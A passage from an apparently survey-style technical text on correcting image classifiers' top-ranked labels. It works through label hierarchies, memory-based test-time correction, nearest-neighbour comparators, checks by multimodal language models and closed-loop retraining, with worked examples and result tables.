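Santurkar and colleagues note that WordNet's branches vary widely in size, with the part under "dog" 25 times as large as the part under "cat". Adding up the probabilities of all dog labels therefore includes many more terms than doing the same for cats. This matters most when an unfamiliar image makes a classifier spread its probability thinly. If it did so evenly over 1,000 labels, 50 dog labels would total 5% and two cat labels 0.2%, even with no evidence of a dog.

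As an invented example, suppose a classifier has 50 dog labels and two cat labels. Shown a blurry tabby, it gives tabby 24%, the other cat 10%, pug 8% and the other 49 dogs 1% each. Shown a clearer picture of a pug, it gives pug 30%, the other dogs 1% each, tabby 8% and the other cat 2%.

| Score | Tabby picture: cats | Tabby picture: dogs | Pug picture: cats | Pug picture: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
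| Total probability | 34% | 57% | 10% | 79% |
| Average per label | 17% | 1.1% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Total × ln(1000 / number of labels) | 2.11 | 1.71 | 0.62 | 2.37 |

A rule that picks the category with the highest total probability, then its most probable label, mislabels the tabby as a pug. Dividing each category's total by its number of labels corrects this error but causes another. On the other picture, it ranks cats above dogs and chooses "tabby", with 8% probability, over the correct label, with 30%.

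The last row uses a milder adjustment from a rule called expected information, which Plaud and colleagues include in their comparison. It multiplies each total by the logarithm of how much the category narrows down the list of labels. Researchers designed the rule for deciding how specific an answer should be, but in this example it also picks the right category both times. Keeping the first choice gives the same result and needs no tree, so normalisation here only prevents errors that the category vote would otherwise introduce.

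Multiplying each label's probability by its category's total is safer than choosing the category first. For the tabby picture, tabby scores 0.24 × 0.34 = 0.082 and pug scores 0.08 × 0.57 = 0.046, so tabby keeps its lead. Zhang and colleagues got 70.2% accuracy when they forced the answer to come from the most probable of seven movement groups. Weighting all 52 labels by group probability raised accuracy to 73.3%, because a label outside the top group could still win.

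Ge and colleagues' rescoring has a subtler version of the size problem. Each label keeps the best score among its alternative names, so a label with ten names is more likely to get a high score by luck than a label with one. Only 350 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have narrower categories below them. Restricting the candidates to five limits the effect but does not remove it.

As well as being limited by its size, WordNet wasn't designed to group things by appearance, which a visual correction needs. It puts "umbrella" and "roof" under "covering", though they look nothing alike. Santurkar and colleagues rebuilt the tree by hand, removing categories like "covering" and moving "dog" to the same level as "cat" and "flower". People then sorted pictures into the new categories more accurately than into the original WordNet categories.

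### Milder mistakes and fewer mistakes

Much of the research on label trees aims to reduce *mistake severity*, which is how far a wrong answer is from the right one. For example, mistaking a car for a bus is less severe than mistaking it for a lamppost. The usual measure is the height in the tree of the lowest common ancestor of the predicted and true labels, averaged over all wrong answers.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, minimise this kind of distance directly. Their rule chooses the label $k$ with the lowest expected distance from the truth:

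$$R(k) = \sum_j C_{kj}\, p_j$$

where $C_{kj}$ is that height for labels $k$ and $j$. In the flower and vehicle example, the distance is 1 between labels with the same parent and 2 between a plant and a vehicle. Using the fine network's probabilities, the expected distances are 1.15 for rose, 1.50 for tulip, 1.10 for bus and 1.25 for car.

The rule therefore changes "rose" to "bus" without using a coarse network or processing the image again. If the probabilities are right, this raises the chance of a wrong answer from 60% to 65%, but the expected mistake is milder because if "bus" is wrong, the object may still be a car. That could be sensible in a car's vision system, but it lowers the expected score on an accuracy test. Karthik and colleagues also prove that, for any tree, the rule never changes a first choice with more than 50% confidence, so it can't correct mistakes made above that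 level.

Average severity can mislead because it covers only the mistakes. If a classifier makes 100 mistakes of height 3 and then adds 100 of height 1, its average severity falls from 3 to 2 while its errors double. In Jain and colleagues' main iNaturalist comparison, a training method that gives partial credit to related labels had the lowest severity, 1.82 against 2.39 for ordinary training, but it misclassified 74.7% of the images, while ordinary training misclassified 36.4%. One remedy is to average over all images and count right answers as zero, which gives 1.36 for that method and 0.87 for ordinary training. But that average largely follows accuracy, as *Hier-COS* (2025) points out, so neither average is enough without top-1 accuracy.

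Trees reduce the severity of mistakes fairly reliably. Liu and Zhuang compared an ordinary network with one that makes a separate decision at each branch of a tree of aircraft types. The two were about equally accurate, but the tree-based network got the manufacturer right in 46.2% of its mistakes, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary one. Hierarchical Ensembles are unusual in improving both severity and accuracy. On iNaturalist, severity fell from 2.39 to 2.15 as accuracy rose.

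Plaud and colleagues blurred photographs step by step and compared rules for turning the same probabilities into an answer. As the blur increased, rules designed for a tree-based score beat the usual rules on that score by a wider margin. Part of the advantage comes from answering less precisely. For example, the usual rule gives a specific wrong breed for a heavily blurred golden retriever, while a tree-based rule answers "hunting dog". That answer is true and useful, but it would not count as a rescue on ImageNet, where the answer has to be one of the 1,000 labels.

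### Newer ways to use the tree

Liang and Davis (2025), in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, continue Ge and colleagues' approach of improving the label text. They ask a language model how each class differs in appearance from its neighbours in the tree, and give CLIP the answers as descriptions. For example, they compare a cleaver directly with a letter opener, but use a single comparison with "power tool" to cover chainsaws, drills and similar classes. The descriptions are written to distinguish related labels before CLIP classifies any image, and they are used for every image.

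| Method, with a larger CLIP model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet severity | Mean accuracy, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's standard phrasings | 76.58% | 5.46 | 76.19% |
| Lowest expected distance (Karthik and colleagues) | 76.46% | 5.39 | 76.21% |
| Generated descriptions, no tree | 76.53% | 5.42 | 77.51% |
| Scores combined across tree levels | 68.65% | 7.09 | 73.51% |
| Generated descriptions using the tree (Liang and Davis) | 77.12% | 5.38 | 78.49% |

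The ImageNet gain over standard phrasings is 0.54 points, close to the 0.38 that Ge and colleagues' names added to the same kind of baseline. Across the five datasets, the tree-based descriptions beat those written without a tree by about one point. Combining scores from several levels of the same tree, however, lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost eight points. All five datasets contain ordinary images, so these gains may not carry over to shifted images.

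In text classification, *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) shows how much the effect of using broad categories can depend on the classifier. Two systems, Jev and Laya, chose a fine label either directly or through a broad category. Combining the probabilities from the two stages lowered Jev's accuracy on three datasets, from 72.2% to 60.4%, from 91.0% to 68.1%, and from 83.3% to 66.9%, but raised Laya's. On the first dataset, Laya chose the correct broad category more often than Jev (89.2% against 76.6%), but its fine labels were less accurate.

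## How can each candidate be checked against further evidence?

A tree of labels is the same for every image, so it can't show whether a particular picture looks more like a violin or a cello. Some methods therefore test each candidate against the image. The evidence can come from stored pictures of each candidate, written descriptions, small patches of the image, or a second model that answers questions about the image.

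### Fitting the image into each candidate's memory

Test-Time Correction, which Oh and colleagues built for CLIP, keeps a small memory of images for every class. For each new image, it takes the three highest-scoring classes and measures how well the image fits with those stored under each one. The stored images come from the test images themselves, so the method needs no labelled examples. It also leaves CLIP unchanged.

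The memory stores each picture as its *features*, the list of numbers that CLIP's image network produces (512 of them for ViT-B/16). A memory can reproduce a new image exactly if the image's features are a weighted sum of the stored ones. Otherwise even the closest weighted sum misses by some distance, the reconstruction error:

$$d(S_y, x) = \lVert P_y x - x \rVert$$

Here $x$ is the image's features, $S_y$ is the set of all weighted sums that class $y$'s memory can produce, and $P_y x$ is the member of $S_y$ closest to $x$.

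A low error counts in a candidate's favour. Test-Time Correction also runs a less obvious test on every pair of candidates. It adds the image to one candidate's memory, as if that label were right, and measures how much better the enlarged memory reproduces the pictures stored for the other candidate. This improvement is the *divergence shift*:

$$\delta_{y \to r}(x) = d(S_y, S_r) - d(\tilde{S}_y, S_r)$$

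where $d(S_y, S_r)$ is the average error when class $y$'s memory reproduces class $r$'s stored pictures, and $\tilde{S}_y$ is the same memory with the image added. If a violin joins the cellos, the cello memory becomes much better at reproducing violins. A large shift from cello to violin is therefore evidence against "cello".

The final score combines the error with the shifts in both directions:

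$$E_y(x) = d(S_y, x) + \sum_{r \neq y} \left[\delta_{y \to r}(x) - \delta_{r \to y}(x)\right]$$

The candidate with the lowest score becomes the answer.

In the cartoon violin example, the network's first choice was "cello". Suppose there are only two candidates, each memory holds one picture, and each picture's features are three numbers. The violin image's features are (0.48, 0.80, 0.36).

| | Cello | Violin |
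|---|---|---|
| Stored picture | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Closest match to the image | (0.48, 0, 0) | (0, 0.80, 0) |
| Reconstruction error | 0.877 | 0.600 |
| Error on the other class's picture | 1 | 1 |
| The same error with the image added | 0.410 | 0.600 |
| Divergence shift | 0.590 | 0.400 |
| Score | 0.877 + 0.590 − 0.400 = 1.07 | 0.600 + 0.400 − 0.590 = 0.41 |

Violin has the lower score and replaces cello. The 0.410 comes from (0, 0.83, 0.37), the closest point to the stored violin that the cello memory can reach once it includes the image.

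Reconstruction error alone would also have led to violin here, but the shifts widen the gap from 0.28 to 0.66. On real images, most of the improvement comes from the shifts. With ViT-B/16 on ordinary ImageNet, CLIP's first choices were 69.7% accurate. Choosing among the three candidates by reconstruction error alone lowered accuracy to 68.5%, while using only the shifts raised it to 71.5%. Using the full score raised it to 71.6%.

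The example leaves out one detail, a small constant $\lambda$ known as a ridge term:

$$P_y = B_y^\top (B_y B_y^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} B_y$$

where each row of $B_y$ is one stored picture and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without $\lambda$, adding any image that isn't already an exact mixture of the stored ones changes $P_y$ by the same amount, 1, even if the image is almost identical to a stored picture. With a ridge term, the change depends on how poorly the image fits. If a memory holds one picture and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a near copy (cosine similarity 0.99) changes $P_y$ by 0.13, and a completely unrelated picture changes it by 0.91.

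After each decision, the method adds the image's features to the chosen class's memory. Each memory holds features from at most 16 images, and once it is full, a new entry replaces the one with the lowest confidence. Early in the test, when the candidates' memories are still empty, the method keeps the network's top-ranked class.

### Results on shifted images

Oh and colleagues averaged their results over three random orders of the test images. The order made little difference, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.2 points or less on ImageNet and its variants. In the table, the accuracies before correction come from the paper's hit rates.

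| Test set | ViT-B/16 | Gain | Share of near misses gained | ResNet-50 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.72% → 71.57% | +1.85 | 10% | 61.32% → 62.58% | +1.26 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.20% → 64.18% | +0.98 | 5% | 54.13% → 54.85% | +0.72 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.39% → 52.35% | +2.96 | 15% | 36.30% → 38.85% | +2.55 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.04% → 78.64% | +0.60 | 5% | 61.19% → 61.40% | +0.21 |
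| ImageNet-A | 50.87% → 51.85% | +0.98 | 4% | 23.84% → 23.44% | −0.40 |

The fourth column divides the accuracy gain by the share of images whose right label ranked second or third. Even on the best set, the gain was only 15% of that share. With ViT-B/16, the average gain on the four shifted sets is 1.4 points here, compared with 2.3 points over the lower baselines in the paper's main results.

ImageNet-Sketch probably gains most because its memories fill up with sketches. Earlier sketches of cellos show how a cello looks in black and white, which CLIP's text labels don't describe. ImageNet-V2 has only ten photographs per class, so a typical memory never reaches its limit of 16. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP initially misclassifies three-quarters of the images, which may have filled its memories with mistakes.

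Adding ten altered copies of each image helped more than checking the candidates did. Average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 61.8% to 65.7%, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose ten points. This was the best result among the methods compared for ViT-B/16, but another method that used 63 copies did slightly better with a smaller network, ViT-B/32.

Checking more than three candidates helps only slightly and slows the correction step. Three candidates require six divergence shifts per image, five require 20 and eight require 56. Allowing up to five candidates on uncertain images made the step 20% slower, and allowing up to eight made it 43% slower. With three candidates, it handles about 2,000 images per second once CLIP has computed their features.

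In most breaks, the two best scores were close. On ImageNet and its variants, the median gap between them was 0.40 for right answers and 0.06 for breaks. Typical breaks involved labels that mean almost the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "projectile" and "missile". No further evidence about the picture could reliably separate such labels. Test-Time Correction changes the answer however small the gap is, so requiring a minimum gap might prevent some of these breaks.

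### When the memory starts with mistakes

The memories begin with CLIP's own confident predictions, some of which are wrong. Averaged over eleven datasets, about 76% of the initial entries were in the right class with ViT-B/16 and 70% with ResNet-50.

To test whether the method recovers from a bad start, Oh and colleagues filled the memories with labelled training pictures and deliberately misfiled most or all of them. When every entry started out wrong, the share of correct entries rose to 73% with ViT-B/16 as new images replaced old ones, and accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 71.1% from a normal start. Recovery is possible because CLIP still supplies the three candidates and the confidence used to decide which entries to replace.

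The misfiled pictures came from random classes, however. CLIP's real mistakes are mostly look-alikes, and these can do more harm. The earlier example shows why, if the cello memory gains a second picture:

| Cello memory | Cello's score | Violin's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) only | 1.07 | 0.41 | violin |
| plus an unrelated picture, (0, 0, 1) | 1.50 | −0.10 | violin |
| plus a misfiled violin, (0, 1, 0) | 0.16 | 0.80 | cello |

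The unrelated picture increases the right answer's lead. The misfiled violin lets the cello memory reproduce most of the image, so the wrong answer wins and the image is stored in the cello memory as another misfiled violin. One wrong entry matters much less in a memory of 16 pictures. But the effect could persist if a quarter of the entries are wrong and most of those come from one similar class, and the test with random errors can't rule that out.

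Replacing the least confident entries helps only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) examined versions of CLIP that adapt by making their own predictions more certain. On the most heavily damaged images in ImageNet-C, these versions' wrong predictions also became highly confident, and one version averaged only 25.2% accuracy. Test-Time Correction avoids part of this problem because it never retrains CLIP, but none of its 15 test datasets contains artificially damaged images.

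Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods and found that no approach was best for every kind of shift. Among methods that change CLIP's parameters, the gains came mainly from evidence in the test images and reliable proxies, and less from heavy optimisation. This is consistent with using a memory, provided its entries are reliable.

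### Comparing the image with labelled examples

Checking candidates against labelled photographs avoids most entries filed under the wrong class. *PCNN* ("probable-class nearest neighbors"; Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses such photographs to correct classifiers of bird species, car models and dog breeds.

The method takes the ten labels with the highest scores and finds, for each one, the training photograph of that class that most resembles the new image. A second network, the comparator, then estimates how likely it is that the two pictures show the same class. Multiplying this estimate by the classifier's original probability gives the new score:

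$$s_y = p_y \times C(x, n_y)$$

where $p_y$ is the original probability of label $y$, $n_y$ is the chosen photograph and $C$ is the comparator's score, from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows a lazuli bunting, but the classifier's first choice is "indigo bunting":

| Candidate | Original probability | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
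| blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Keeping the original probability in the product makes it harder to overturn a confident answer. If the first choice has 95% and another label has 3%, the comparator's score for the other label must be about 32 times as high before the answer changes. The table shows the effect for ResNet-50 classifiers:

| Images | Classifier alone | Reordered by the comparator alone | Reordered by the product |
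|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, stronger classifier | 85.83% | 87.72% | 88.59% |
| 200 bird species, weaker classifier | 62.98% | 71.63% | 74.46% |
| 196 car models | 89.73% | 89.90% | 91.06% |
| 120 dog breeds | 85.82% | 83.39% | 86.31% |

On dogs, the comparator alone lowered accuracy, while the product raised it by half a percentage point. The right breed was in the top ten for 99.5% of the dog pictures, so the product achieved less than 4% of the possible gain. With the stronger bird classifier, it achieved about a fifth of the possible gain.

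The comparator can also work with classifiers that were not used to train it. When Nguyen and colleagues paired the comparator from the stronger bird classifier with the weaker one, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 83.6%. Most of that gain probably comes from replacing a weak network with a better one. The comparator was built from a network trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, and was 86.9% accurate by itself when matching each image against all the training photographs. With the weak classifier, the comparator alone did slightly better than the product, at 84.5%.

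The comparator was trained on pairs of similar classes that the classifier had ranked near the top. When the pairs of different species came from random classes instead, final accuracy on birds fell from 88.6% to 86.6%. The comparison also had to be learned. Reordering the ten labels by cosine similarity between the classifier's own features gave 60.2% accuracy, far below the 85.8% of the classifier's first choices. Oh and colleagues saw a similar drop, to 62.1% on ImageNet, when they replaced reconstruction error with straight-line distance. In both cases the right label was usually among the candidates, and accuracy fell because a poor comparison selected a different one.

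Running the comparator ten times per image made the system about seven times slower than the classifier alone. Skipping every label with less than 1% probability cut the average to 2.5 comparisons per image and more than halved the running time, but lowered accuracy on birds by 0.08 points.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method only on ordinary photographs like those used for training, not under distribution shift. If the new images were sketches, the stored examples would still be photographs, and the comparator would have learned only to compare photographs with each other. In Test-Time Correction, the stored examples match the new style, but some of their labels are wrong. A few labelled images in the new style, if available, would solve both problems.

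The same examples can also help people, but with a familiar trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues showed 60 volunteers a bird, the system's answer and five labelled photographs, and asked whether the answer was right. When the photographs came from five candidate species instead of only the predicted one, volunteers rejected more of the wrong answers (49%, up from 22%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (80%, down from 91%). Their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 65%, but half of the system's answers in the study were wrong, whereas on the full test set 88.6% are right. At the same acceptance and rejection rates, volunteers judging the full test set would be about 76% accurate with photographs of five species, compared with 83% with photographs of only the predicted one.

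### Describing the differences between candidates

Each candidate can be checked against written descriptions instead of stored pictures. In *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification*, Yi, Ren and colleagues (2024) take CLIP's top five labels, form all ten pairs, and ask ChatGPT how the two classes in each pair differ in a photo. For butterflies and dragonflies, one answer was that butterflies have larger and more colourful wings. CLIP then scores the image against both sets of descriptions, and the method picks the label with the largest total lead over the other four. Because the method adds up the leads instead of counting how many pairs each label wins, a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.

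This step raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points with four versions of CLIP. With ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.5%. On ImageNet-V2, whose newer photographs are only a mild shift from the originals, the same step changed accuracy by between −0.33 and +0.03 points. The lack of any gain is surprising because the descriptions were as true of the new photographs as of the old ones. Perhaps the wording or other settings happened to suit the original test set.

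### Evidence from the image's own patches

The patches in a vision transformer can also provide evidence that its final answer may not reflect. In the network that Bersch and colleagues studied, the patches form a 14-by-14 grid, and the final classification layer can assign a label to each patch as well as to the whole image. Their rule for swapping the first and second choices depends on where each label has support on the grid.

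For a label $c$, the rule takes the patches that predict it in the second-to-last block of the network and measures their average distance from their own centre:

$$\text{spread}(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_c|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_c} \lVert \mathbf{x}_p - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_c \rVert$$

where $\mathcal{P}_c$ is the set of those patches, $\mathbf{x}_p$ is a patch's position and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_c$ is the centre. If four neighbouring patches forming a square predict "violin", their spread is 0.7. If four patches near the corners of the image, nine steps apart, predict "airship", their spread is 6.4. The compact cluster is more likely to be an object, and the scattered one is more likely to be background.

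In mistakes where many patches had found the right object, the second choice had the tighter cluster about 82% of the time. When the network was clearly right, this happened only 33% of the time. The rule swaps the two labels if all three conditions hold:

- The first choice's spread exceeds the second's by more than 1 patch.
- The gap between their logits is less than 1.
- The distance between the two classes is more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how ten classifiers represent them.

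The table shows what happened on the 75,000 pasted images as the conditions changed. The rescues include every kind of mistake.

| Spread difference above | Logit gap below | Class distance above | Rescues | Breaks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | no limit | 1,957 | 185 | +2.4 points |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | no limit | 5,041 | 953 | +5.5 points |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | no limit | 6,434 | 1,574 | +6.5 points |
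| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4,705 | 456 | +5.7 points |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4,452 | 265 | +5.6 points |

The authors selected the version in the fourth row. Adding the limit on class distance to the rule in the second row removed more than half of the breaks but only 7% of the rescues. The loosest rule had the highest net gain, but it broke more than three times as many right answers as the selected one.

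The distance limit suits these images, where the wrong label often comes from a background that has little to do with the object. It would be less useful on ordinary photographs, where many of the errors that a second pass could fix are between similar classes. For example, the limit would probably prevent a swap between violin and cello because they are too similar.

Bersch and colleagues offer the rule only as a diagnostic, and its gains also depend heavily on the network. With the same thresholds, four other vision transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. The smallest of them, ViT-S/16, more often found the object in few or no patches, so there was less for the rule to recover.

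### Asking a multimodal model

Multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, can check candidates without stored examples or access to the classifier's inner layers. In *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification*, An, Kim and Yoon (2025) start with a classifier's top five labels and ask the language model whether the picture contains the first one. If it doesn't answer yes, they ask about the second, and so on. The first label to get a yes becomes the answer.

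The test used all 50,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images and LLaVA, a family of openly available multimodal models. The table gives accuracy measured against a corrected set of ImageNet labels.

| Classifier | Language model | Classifier alone | Every image checked | Only uncertain images checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 77.4% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-50 | LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 77.4% | 76.9% | 79.0% |
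| CLIP, a larger version | LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 77.0% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

Checking every image lowered accuracy in all three cases, but checking only low-confidence images raised it. For images that ResNet-50 classified with confidence below 50%, the larger LLaVA model raised accuracy from 33.0% to 40.4%, and the smaller one raised it to 36.3%.

The results are interesting because these language models are poor classifiers on their own. The extra accuracy in the last row can't come from a better image network, since the larger CLIP model uses the same one as LLaVA-1.6. An and colleagues argue that the language model receives a rough description of the scene, which is too vague to pick one label out of 1,000 but often detailed enough to reject an implausible one. In their example, ResNet-50 labels a picture of a microphone "bathing cap" because a man in the background wears a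 cap. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, rejects the label because the cap seems to belong to a uniform and there is no water nearby.

This kind of reasoning could lead the language model to reject a correct label under shift. A real bathing cap pasted onto a street scene, for example, would also have no water nearby, so the model might rule it out. The fixed order of the questions could also cause errors. If the picture shows a violin and the model answers yes when asked whether it could be a cello, the process stops before the question about violins. Comparing the candidates directly would avoid that, but the question would be harder.

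An and colleagues used no shifted test sets. An earlier method, *Machine Vision Therapy* (2023), was designed for unfamiliar data. It estimates how often a classifier mistakes each class for another, uses these estimates to find likely errors, and has a multimodal model correct them. It then retrains the classifier on the corrected labels, so the multimodal model doesn't have to check every future image.

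Good scores on multiple-choice tests are weak evidence that a multimodal model can check a classifier's candidate labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that overly easy wrong options inflate such scores. A classifier's top five labels are mostly harder to tell apart, and a model that can tell a violin from a bus may still confuse it with a cello. The same paper found that errors in ImageNet's labels lower measured accuracy, since correcting them raised the scores of multimodal models by up to 10.8 points.

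The language models in An and colleagues' experiments are now far behind the best available, so a stronger one might change fewer correct predictions to wrong ones. Their small trial with GPT-4V suggests this. On 50 randomly chosen images for which ResNet-50's confidence was below 99%, accuracy rose from 62% to 78%, a net gain of eight images.

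## What happens when the network looks again with its candidates in mind?

The methods below change the classifier's own computation, unlike comparisons with stored pictures or written descriptions. They use the first ranking to choose which features the network strengthens, which classes it trains on again, or which part of the image it processes. The network then ranks the labels again. In most of these methods the new ranking can cover every label, so the correct label can come first even if it wasn't among the original candidates, and Hit@k is no longer a strict upper limit on accuracy. However, a wrong first ranking can make the second one wrong too.

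### Feedback inside the network

Most image networks pass information in one direction, from pixels to labels. Their layers produce *feature maps*, grids that show where in the image a learned pattern appears. In *Deep Networks with Internal Selective Attention through Feedback Connections*, Stollenga, Masci and colleagues (2014) added connections that run backwards. Their network, dasNet, first classifies the image. A controller then uses the class probabilities, the activity of the layer just before them and the average activity of each feature map to set each map's weight for the next pass.

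Five rounds of feedback reduced the error rate from 9.61% to 9.22% on ordinary CIFAR-10 and from 34.54% to 33.78% on CIFAR-100. In one example, dasNet first labelled a cat as a dog, then switched to "cat" after a single round. A smaller version did best with the number of rounds it had trained with, and slightly worse with more.

In *Look and Think Twice*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015) fed back a label instead of a summary of the network's activity. Their network uses the label as a goal and adjusts its hidden units to match, which suppresses parts of the image that have little to do with the label. According to *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention* (2025), this method classified images and located objects in them better than GoogLeNet and VGG, two standard networks of the time. The choice of label matters, however, because looking for a cello could suppress the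 details that identify a violin.

Li, Jie and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Rethinking*, fed back only the class probabilities. A small added layer turns the probabilities $p$ into a weight for each of the $C$ feature maps in an earlier layer:

$$a_i = \frac{C\,e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad u = Wp + b$$

The network learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled training images. The weights always average 1, so the second pass can strengthen some maps only by weakening others. If $u$ is 1, 0 and 0 for three maps, their weights are 1.73, 0.64 and 0.64.

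On handwritten digits with cluttered backgrounds, the network used similar weights for 7 and 9 when both were likely labels for a digit. These weights strengthened a map that responds to the left side of a rounded shape and is usually more active for a 9. The error rate across all the cluttered digits fell from 6.92% to 3.57%.

The gains on photographs were smaller. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues' best ordinary network had an error rate of 31.32%. Training it for longer without feedback lowered this to 30.14%, and the same amount of training with feedback lowered it to 28.76%, so extra training accounts for nearly half of the improvement. On ImageNet, feedback raised VGG's top-1 accuracy by about 1 point on the validation images but by more than 4 points on the training images. Top-5 error also fell, from 10.05% to 9.16%, which could not have come from reordering the original five labels.

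This feedback adds knowledge, learned from familiar images, about which features separate which candidates. It adds no evidence about the picture, because the probabilities come from the same pixels. Neither Stollenga and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested such feedback under distribution shift. If the network's top candidates for a line drawing of a violin are "cello" and "bow", the feedback will strengthen features that separate photographs of those two.

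### Training again on the candidates

*Boost Test-Time Performance with Closed-Loop Inference* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) goes further and retrains the classifier at test time. Its method, Closed-Loop Inference, has five steps.

1. Find the doubtful images. If the classifier's confidence is at least 70%, the first choice stands. All other images go on to the next step.
2. Group them. A clustering algorithm sorts the doubtful images into 400 groups with similar lists of class probabilities.
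3. Choose the candidates. The method averages the probabilities within each group and takes the ten classes with the highest averages.
4. Retrain. It gathers the original training images of those ten classes and trains the network on them for five rounds.
5. Predict again. The retrained network labels every image in the group, and the method then restores the original weights before it moves to the next group.

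The training in step 4 combines the usual classification loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart. Adding the contrastive loss raised accuracy by 0.44 points with ResNet-18 and 0.18 points with ResNet-50.

Niu and colleagues counted rescues and breaks on the 50,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images:

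| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rescues | Breaks | Breaks per 100 rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 72.20% | 2,491 | 1,269 | 51 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 77.65% | 1,925 | 1,165 | 61 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 79.41% | 1,572 | 1,022 | 65 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on 940 million images | 82.69% | 83.27% | 1,073 | 784 | 73 |

As the starting accuracy rises, rescues become rarer and breaks cancel a larger share of them. Rescues typically involved look-alikes, such as king crab and Dungeness crab or wok and frying pan. Some breaks were arguably not mistakes, because the image contained several objects and the network switched from the labelled one to another. Niu and colleagues suggest that other breaks happen because the network loses some of what it had learned while it trains on ten classes.

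The focus on the candidates matters more than the extra training. Training ResNet-18 for a similar number of steps on all 1,000 classes raised accuracy by only 0.38 points, compared with 2.44 for Closed-Loop Inference. The second pass uses no new data, since the network had already trained on every one of those photographs. It improves accuracy by briefly devoting the whole network to a few classes that the network confuses.

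### Why ten candidates, and at what cost

Test-Time Correction gained little from more than three candidates, but Closed-Loop Inference needs more. Niu and colleagues tried values of K from 3 to 20 and found that the gain levelled off at about 7 and was much smaller below 5. The likely reason is the grouping. Suppose a group contains three images with these invented probabilities:

| Image | Cello | Violin | Banjo |
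|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| C, which shows a banjo | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Group average | 50% | 30% | 20% |

With K = 2, the network retrains only on cellos and violins. "Banjo" is the second choice for image C but isn't among the group's candidates, so the retraining doesn't help the network recognise banjos. A larger K makes such omissions rarer.

Treating each image separately would avoid the problem, but it took about 1.75 minutes per image, compared with 1.71 seconds for the grouped version, and was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate (71.86% against 71.80%, with a confidence threshold of 60%). Even the grouped version is slow. Niu and colleagues report 1.77 seconds per image for their main settings, so 50,000 images would take about 25 hours on one graphics processor. The method also needs the original training images, and grouping saves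 time only when many test images arrive together.

Switching to a larger network is usually a better use of extra computation than Closed-Loop Inference. ResNet-50 needs about 2.3 times as many operations per image as ResNet-18 and is 6.4 points more accurate without a second pass, while Closed-Loop Inference adds 2.4 points to ResNet-18. The method makes most sense when no better network is available and a slow answer is acceptable. Niu and colleagues give medical images as an example.

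### Retraining on clean photographs under shift

Niu and colleagues also tested the method on damaged photographs from ImageNet-C, but only in combination with Test-Time Training. This earlier method adjusts the network on the unlabelled test images by training it to recognise how far each one has been rotated. The table gives averages over the fifteen types of damage, calculated from their ResNet-50 results at the three mildest of the five severities.

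| Severity | ResNet-50 alone | With Test-Time Training | With Closed-Loop Inference as well | Types of damage where Closed-Loop Inference helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.76% | 65.43% | 66.78% | 15 of 15 |
| 2 | 48.15% | 59.13% | 59.89% | 14 of 15 |
| 3 | 38.60% | 53.88% | 54.07% | 9 of 15 |

Test-Time Training becomes more useful as the damage gets worse, but the average gain from Closed-Loop Inference shrinks from 1.35 points to 0.19. At severity 3, Closed-Loop Inference lowers accuracy for all three kinds of noise and three of the four kinds of blur. Niu and colleagues attribute this to retraining on clean photographs, which differ too much from the damaged ones. A network that has just learned to separate cellos from violins in clean photographs may rely on fine details that noise or blur has destroyed. The researchers suggest damaging the training images in similar ways, but this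 requires knowing the kind of damage in advance.

The ranking of the two methods reverses on undamaged photographs. In a separate comparison with a fully trained ResNet-50, Test-Time Training lowered accuracy from 74.40% to 73.25%, while Closed-Loop Inference raised it to 75.96%. Adapting to unfamiliar images and separating similar classes seem to be different problems, and separating similar classes matters less as the shift grows.

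### Why this class and not another?

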